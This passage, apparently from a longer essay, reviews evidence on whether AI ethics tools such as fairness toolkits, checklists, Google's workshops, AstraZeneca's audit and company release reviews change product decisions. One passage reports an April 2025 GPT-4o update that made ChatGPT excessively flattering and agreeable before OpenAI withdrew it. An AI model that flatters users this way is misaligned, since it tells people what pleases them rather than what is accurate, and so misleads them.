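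If a company can't train everyone at once, some teams will have to wait whether or not it chooses them at random. Executives might object that it is unfair to deny those teams a helpful tool, but this objection is weak because the wait is unavoidable and it is too early to call the tool helpful.

Outside researchers could make the results more believable if the company agreed beforehand to let them publish whatever they found, perhaps without naming the company. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should report any support from companies whose products they are evaluating, and a firm testing its own ethics tool has a similar stake in the result. A company that won't go this far could still randomise the order of training and keep its usual release records for someone to analyse later, which would cost very little.

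## What happened when tools were used inside companies

Until companies run such trials, the best evidence from real workplaces comes from researchers' observations and interviews, and from companies' own accounts of products they delayed or restricted. Little of this evidence shows an AI ethics tool changing a release. It is more useful for finding where a tool stopped having an effect.

### Decoupling, box-checking and ethics washing

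The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed the idea of decoupling in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A hospital without the expected policies may lose funding and respect, but following every policy closely could disrupt its daily work, so managers let practice differ from policy. They can do this without anyone lying, by keeping goals vague, inspecting very little and trusting staff to do their jobs.

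Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, name the two gaps that Ali and colleagues found in AI ethics work. Policy-practice decoupling means staff don't follow a policy, and means-ends decoupling means they follow it without getting the intended result. Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because auditors and funders increasingly check whether organisations carry out their policies, which is much easier than checking whether the policies work.

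The two gaps need different remedies. If engineers never run a required fairness test, the company could enforce the requirement or give them time to run it. If they run it carefully on data that doesn't resemble the real applicants, enforcement will only produce more misleading results.

Box-checking means completing a required step with little effort or thought, as when an engineer pastes Fairlearn's output into a template without reading it. Ethics washing means misleading outsiders about a company's ethical practices, as when a company advertises its applicant-ranking system as "tested for fairness" despite knowing that the test found a serious gap. Either can happen without the other, since engineers can tick boxes on a form that no outsider sees, and a company with no forms can publish misleading principles.

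### Templates that data scientists ignored

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes data scientists who skipped fairness questions or completed ethics templates only for clients. Staff may follow little of a template, even if it looks like a policy in action. The researchers originally set out to help a technology organisation improve its templates, checklists and audits. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They also spoke informally with developers, interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists, and took more than 50 pages of notes.

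The governance team explained the goals, coached data scientists through the process, checked on their progress and brought in outside experts, including the researchers. The data scientists still did very little, and usually only when their managers asked. After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, and the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

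The researchers suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate fairness only with race and gender, so a project involving neither seemed safe. Staff also put client deadlines first, and the researchers describe no penalty for leaving a section blank. This may be enough to explain why staff left sections blank.

One team didn't follow the process while it was building the product and completed the templates afterwards, which is an example of policy-practice decoupling. This also looks like box-checking, since the team only wanted something to show. Whether it was ethics washing depends on what the clients believed. A client who receives a completed assessment would probably assume it had influenced the design. If the template recorded when the team answered each question, the client could see that the assessment hadn't influenced the design.

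These findings come from one organisation, which did not allow recording, so the researchers relied on notes. They saw only meetings and working sessions and could have missed informal conversations about ethics. They were also helping the governance team, which may have affected what staff told them. Their account of what happened to the templates is more reliable than their explanation of why, because blank sections are easier to observe than motives.

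One developer said she would use the templates only if the company made her. A requirement would presumably get more templates completed, but it might not make anyone think harder about the answers.

### Fairness software taken at face value

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, found something close to box-checking even without a launch date or manager. Between April and June 2022, they interviewed 30 practitioners online, rather than observing them at work, and asked each to work through developing a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, and the other ten had no practical experience of fairness methods. After the first task, these ten received a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and tried a second task, predicting how heavily people would use medical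 services.

The tutorial seemed to help. In the first task, the ten beginners did not think about fairness on their own. In the second, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair and how to balance fairness against accuracy, though some of this discussion was superficial.

Twelve of the 30 participants took the toolkits at face value. They ran every available measure, or declared a model satisfactory once a measure, often an arbitrary one, reached a certain value. Deng and colleagues also report from this study that participants ran every measure. Six of the ten beginners took the toolkits at face value, compared with four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. The groups are small, and people critical of such tools may be more likely to stay in the field, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

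One participant said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". Another thought toolkits helped most by offering so many options that people saw how difficult fairness is. Both effects are plausible, because a long list of measures can make a careful person stop and think but also lets someone in a hurry simply run them all.

Talking to other people may matter more than the software. One beginner said the discussion with the interviewer had changed their view of possible harms more than the toolkit had. The beginners had the tutorial and the interviewer's questions in the same session, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. Ten participants had learned about fairness partly through researchers or colleagues in other disciplines, and all ten chose measures based on how the model would be used. A company that installs Fairlearn might therefore get better results by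 also giving its engineers an experienced colleague to talk to.

If a company's policy only requires testing models for fairness, an engineer who runs every measure has followed it, but she may still not know whether the model is fair. This is an example of means-ends decoupling. Deadlines can't be the only cause because the participants had none, though they may have brought habits from work. Many also said that whoever requested a model had the final say on whether to deploy it, so even a careful analysis might not affect the decision.

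### Moral Imagination workshops at Google

Google has run a programme of Moral Imagination workshops that starts with discussion. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analyse more than 70 of these workshops, which Google teams attended between 2019 and 2025. About 1,000 people took part. A workshop usually lasts one or two days, and the facilitators talk to a team member beforehand to tailor it to the project.

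The facilitators begin with a story about a possible future for the team's technology. Participants play people such as users, regulators or hostile actors, and describe the technology from those people's points of view. The team then discusses which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects and what the team is responsible for. At the end, the team writes "Responsibility Objectives", such as a specific investigation or design change, and adds them to the planning documents it already uses.

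Lange and colleagues identify five conditions for engineers to take a workshop seriously:

- Relevance: the discussion connects with decisions in their own project.
- Inclusivity: junior and non-technical staff can speak and disagree.
- Agency: participants see the ethical questions as theirs to answer.
- Authority: the facilitators know enough about both ethics and the technology to be credible.
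- Alignment: the exercise supports the team's aims and fits into its continuing work.

They also describe 23 "failure modes", or ways for a workshop to go wrong. Nineteen involve one of the conditions, and four arise when two conditions interact. In one workshop, a facilitator got the architecture of the team's system wrong, and several engineers visibly lost interest. A second facilitator, who knew the technology better, admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held, which regained the engineers' interest.

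In another workshop, a senior manager presented the ethical issues as justifications for decisions he had already made. He also posted his thoughts in the group chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone. Junior staff said very little. The facilitators then collected written answers before anyone spoke and invited junior staff by name to contribute, and by the afternoon some were challenging the manager's account. Teams that got on well could agree so quickly that nobody explored an objection.

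Deadlines were a problem here too. Teams approaching a major launch treated thinking about long-term consequences as a luxury, and some might postpone the workshop when they needed it most. Some participants deflected difficult questions by saying, for example, "that's a policy decision".

Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little visible effect afterwards. When teams put their Responsibility Objectives into their planning documents, the objectives kept coming up in later discussions. That is a good reason to write them down, but the teams that did so may have been more committed from the start. A corporate restructuring made one team's objectives irrelevant, although other teams remained interested in that team's presentation and internal website.

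Alignment can also make the workshops less critical. Engineers are more willing to listen if ethics helps them achieve their existing goals, but a facilitator who depends on that goodwill may find it harder to question those goals. Lange and colleagues recognise this as a persistent tension. The workshops invite teams to consider whether some projects should go ahead at all, but none of the five episodes the paper describes in detail ends with a cancelled project or delayed release.

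The evidence comes mainly from workshop materials, facilitators' notes and discussions, and interviews. Lange also observed ten workshops. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google during the research or still do, and the group was assessing a method it had developed. They did not formally measure outcomes or systematically check whether teams carried out their objectives. They acknowledge all this and call their conclusions hypotheses.

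Participation was voluntary, so the researchers have no data on teams that didn't take part. The data scientists who ignored their company's templates would probably not have signed up. Even at Google, someone else on the team had sometimes decided that participants would attend, and some arrived suspicious. A few had been through compulsory ethics training or a review whose recommendations they found impossible to follow. A bad compulsory process can apparently make people less receptive to the next attempt.

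### The work of adapting a checklist

Google's facilitators tailored each workshop to the team, but people who download a checklist usually have to adapt it themselves. In a 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations to adapt the fairness checklist from the 2020 workshops to their own products while explaining their reasoning aloud. Three had used that checklist before and one had used Deon, so most of the others were describing what they would do.

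They would have to decide which items to keep, add legal requirements for their industry, and fit the result into their planning software. They would also have to turn broad questions into tasks. One participant loved an item about who the system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to ask, "What's something actionable?" The applicant-ranking team might interview ten rejected applicants before launch, but someone would have to think of that, persuade the team, and find the applicants.

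Participants mostly expected product, project or program managers to organise this work, because they already handled other compliance tasks. But one called responsibility for the template a "gray zone", and others didn't know who could decide that an item was complete or that a project should stop. A product manager wanted an adviser trained in responsible AI to check the answers. Without one, a team could finish the checklist with nobody qualified to recognise poor answers.

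One participant suggested adding fairness questions to an existing privacy review because people were already tired of reviews. This would save effort and put the questions into an official process, but reviewers might then treat fairness as a minor part of privacy.

Reusing a documentation template without adapting it can leave out important information. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that modified a template for one dataset, then used it for another that seemed similar. The modified version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the new data, and the team could have carefully completed every remaining section without noticing the omission.

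The adaptation also had benefits. A data science manager who worked in healthcare said the team discussed an ethics checklist at the start of each project. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could refer to that conversation and explain that it needed this information to measure differences between groups. The manager also said that data scientists often don't make the final decisions, but a checklist can "help force that conversation" with the people who do. The manager expected people to treat the checklist as "busywork" if a compliance officer simply imposed it on every project.

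The participants' views are reasonable and draw on relevant experience, but the study relied on one-hour interviews and recruited people through the researchers' and participants' contacts. The researchers, who had also designed the checklist, did not test whether teams that adapted it found more problems than teams that used it unchanged.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

A large company has to do this kind of adaptation across many departments. For *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022), Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit of its AI. An ethics audit compares an organisation's conduct with moral principles or norms. AstraZeneca had published its own AI principles and was developing guidance to help staff apply them.

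The audit's main difficulties were familiar management problems. Different parts of the company were very independent, so they needed common standards. Managers had to decide what the audit covered, explain it to staff and persuade them to change how they worked. Measuring the results was also hard.

An audit's scope can determine what it finds. If the hypothetical hiring company limited its audit to machine learning, the auditors would never examine a simple points formula that rejected the same applicants. A very broad scope would make them spend time on spreadsheets that posed little risk.

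An audit like this is well suited to finding policy-practice decoupling because an auditor can compare a written rule with a project's records. To find means-ends decoupling, the auditor would also need to know what happened to patients, applicants or other people after the company followed its rules. Mökander and Floridi explain in detail how AstraZeneca organised the audit, but their case study does not show whether the company's products improved. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research, which helps to explain the unusual access and is a reason for some caution.

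### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

Companies sometimes publish accounts of their release decisions. They choose which ones to publish, and outsiders can rarely tell what would have happened without the review. The accounts are still useful because they concern real products and real dates.

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone would be able to download. He said that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and could not take the model back after release. OpenAI released it as gpt-oss on 5 August, about three and a half weeks later. Before the release, its researchers deliberately trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. The delay put testing ahead of the release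 date, but OpenAI didn't cite a failed test as the reason. As far as outsiders can tell, a senior manager decided that the company needed more time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must apply as its models become more capable, influenced its release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed the relevant threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. It therefore released the model with stricter security and with filters to block dangerous requests in those areas.

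The rule attached a definite consequence to an uncertain test result, as a limit agreed in advance is supposed to do. But Anthropic can also change the rule, and an amendment that took effect eight days before the release narrowed the kinds of insider threat its security had to withstand. The company may have had good reasons, but a team that can revise a limit shortly before launch is less bound by it than a reader of the written policy would assume.

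Microsoft's case involved products more like those in most of the research on AI ethics tools. In June 2022, after a review under its Responsible AI Standard, the company announced that it would retire features that inferred emotions, gender and age from images of faces, and would require customers to apply to use its facial recognition service. Microsoft cited privacy and the lack of scientific agreement about how to define emotions.

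The review may have been decisive, but there was also plenty of outside pressure. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had shown that commercial systems, including Microsoft's, misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021. The review also corrected the product only after the features had been on sale for years.

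OpenAI's review process did not stop the release of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. The company explained in May that its standard tests had looked good and people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results from users. It had no release test for this kind of flattery.

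OpenAI's testers noticed a problem and mentioned it, but the people responsible for the launch gave more weight to the metrics. Public use then exposed the fault. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such concerns, even when other metrics looked good. This rule is better, but it will help only if someone is willing to block a launch when the evidence is a tester's unease.

One way to judge how much a test mattered is to ask what the company would have done with a different result. If Anthropic's tests had ruled out the dangerous capability, as they had for earlier models, the company would presumably have released Claude Opus 4 without the stricter safeguards. The result therefore looks decisive, although Anthropic still had to choose to follow its own rule. Microsoft might have retired its emotion features even after a more favourable review, because the criticism and the prospect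 of regulation would have remained.

None of these cases shows that a downloadable checklist or a fairness library can stop a release. The companies are among the richest in the industry, and three of the decisions involved general-purpose models that attracted much public attention. A small hiring company has fewer reviewers, and its mistakes are much less likely to be reported in the news.

### What counts of reviewed cases leave out

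Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 states that the company's Sensitive Uses programme, which reviews higher-risk projects, had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases concerned generative AI. These figures show that employees use the programme, but not how often its reviews lead to changes.

Suppose two companies each report 300 reviews in a year, with these results:

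| Result of review | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without changes | 285 | 180 |
| Approved with conditions | 15 | 90 |
| Withdrawn by the product team | 0 | 20 |
| Refused | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

Both companies publish the same total, but company B's reviewers appear to have much more influence. Even the fuller figures could be misleading, because company A's teams may fix problems before they submit anything, and company B's conditions may be trivial. A reader would need to know what the conditions were and whether the teams met them before launch.

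The total number of reviews also leaves out projects that nobody submitted. If 1,000 of a company's projects should have been reviewed and only 300 were, the company missed 70% of them. A rise from 300 to 400 reviews might mean that employees had become better at recognising sensitive projects, or only that the company had started more of them.

The total also can't show when a review took place, because advice in the first week of a project counts the same as advice on the day before launch. It doesn't show how often an executive overruled the reviewers either.

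Without revealing its plans for particular products, a company could report how many cases ended in changes, refusals or withdrawals, how many conditions teams had met by launch, and how often executives overruled a decision. It could also ask an independent reviewer to check a random sample of projects that teams had not submitted. The number of refusals would be a poor target, because reviewers who wanted to look strict could refuse a few minor projects and let an important one through.

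### Whether compulsory forms produce only paperwork

A good deal of evidence supports critics of compulsory ethics forms. Staff ignored templates even with an attentive governance team to help them. Practitioners expected an imposed checklist to become busywork, and some of Google's engineers still resented earlier compulsory training. The engineers in the Manchester study also complained about companies that relied on checkboxes to deal with ethics.

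Deng and colleagues raise a more serious concern, which they take from legal research. Lauren Edelman found that when American anti-discrimination law was vague about what companies had to do, they created offices and procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of diligence even where little else had changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and think it may already be emerging in responsible AI. If they are right, a useless form can do harm, because a rejected applicant who sued the hiring company might have to argue against a completed fairness assessment that nobody had read.

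Defenders of compulsory forms can reply that even a dull form creates a record, assigns a duty and gives people a chance to object. If the applicant-ranking engineer has to enter the gap between groups before launch, she can report it without interrupting a meeting. A manager who has to sign the form can't easily claim later that nobody told her. An auditor can compare the date of the signature with the date of the launch. Voluntary tools do none of this for teams that never use them, such as the team of the developer who would complete a template only if her company required it.

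A form can also be worthwhile even if most people complete it thoughtlessly. Suppose each form takes an engineer four hours at $100 an hour, which costs $400. In the earlier hiring example, repairing a serious fault before launch saved the company an expected $200,000. The forms would pay for themselves if one in 500 led to a repair like that.

That calculation favours the form by assuming that the repair would not have happened anyway and that the four hours did not come out of testing time. It also leaves out the harm of making engineers cynical about ethics work. A form that a team completes after launch can't lead to a repair before launch, however little time it takes.

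Anyone can answer yes to "Have you considered fairness?", and that answer gives an engineer who disagrees nothing to point to. A form would be more useful if it recorded the size of the gap, the limit the company had set, and the name of anyone who had accepted a result outside that limit, with their reasons. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators have companies justify trade-offs, record the reasons for their remedies and show how they acted on the risks they found.

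More specific questions would make box-checking harder, but they could also make people more guarded. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read her answer may describe a serious gap as "some variation between groups". Asking for the size of the gap as a number would help, as would requiring the form while there is still time to change the product.

The claim that compulsory forms produce only paperwork is therefore too strong, although it may well be true of forms that nobody reads. But none of the workplace studies compares similar teams with and without a compulsory form, so the case for records and duties rests mostly on reasoning about how people behave when they have to sign something. A company could test part of this case with little effort by having a reviewer read a random tenth of the forms, return the empty ones before launch, and count how many products changed as a result.
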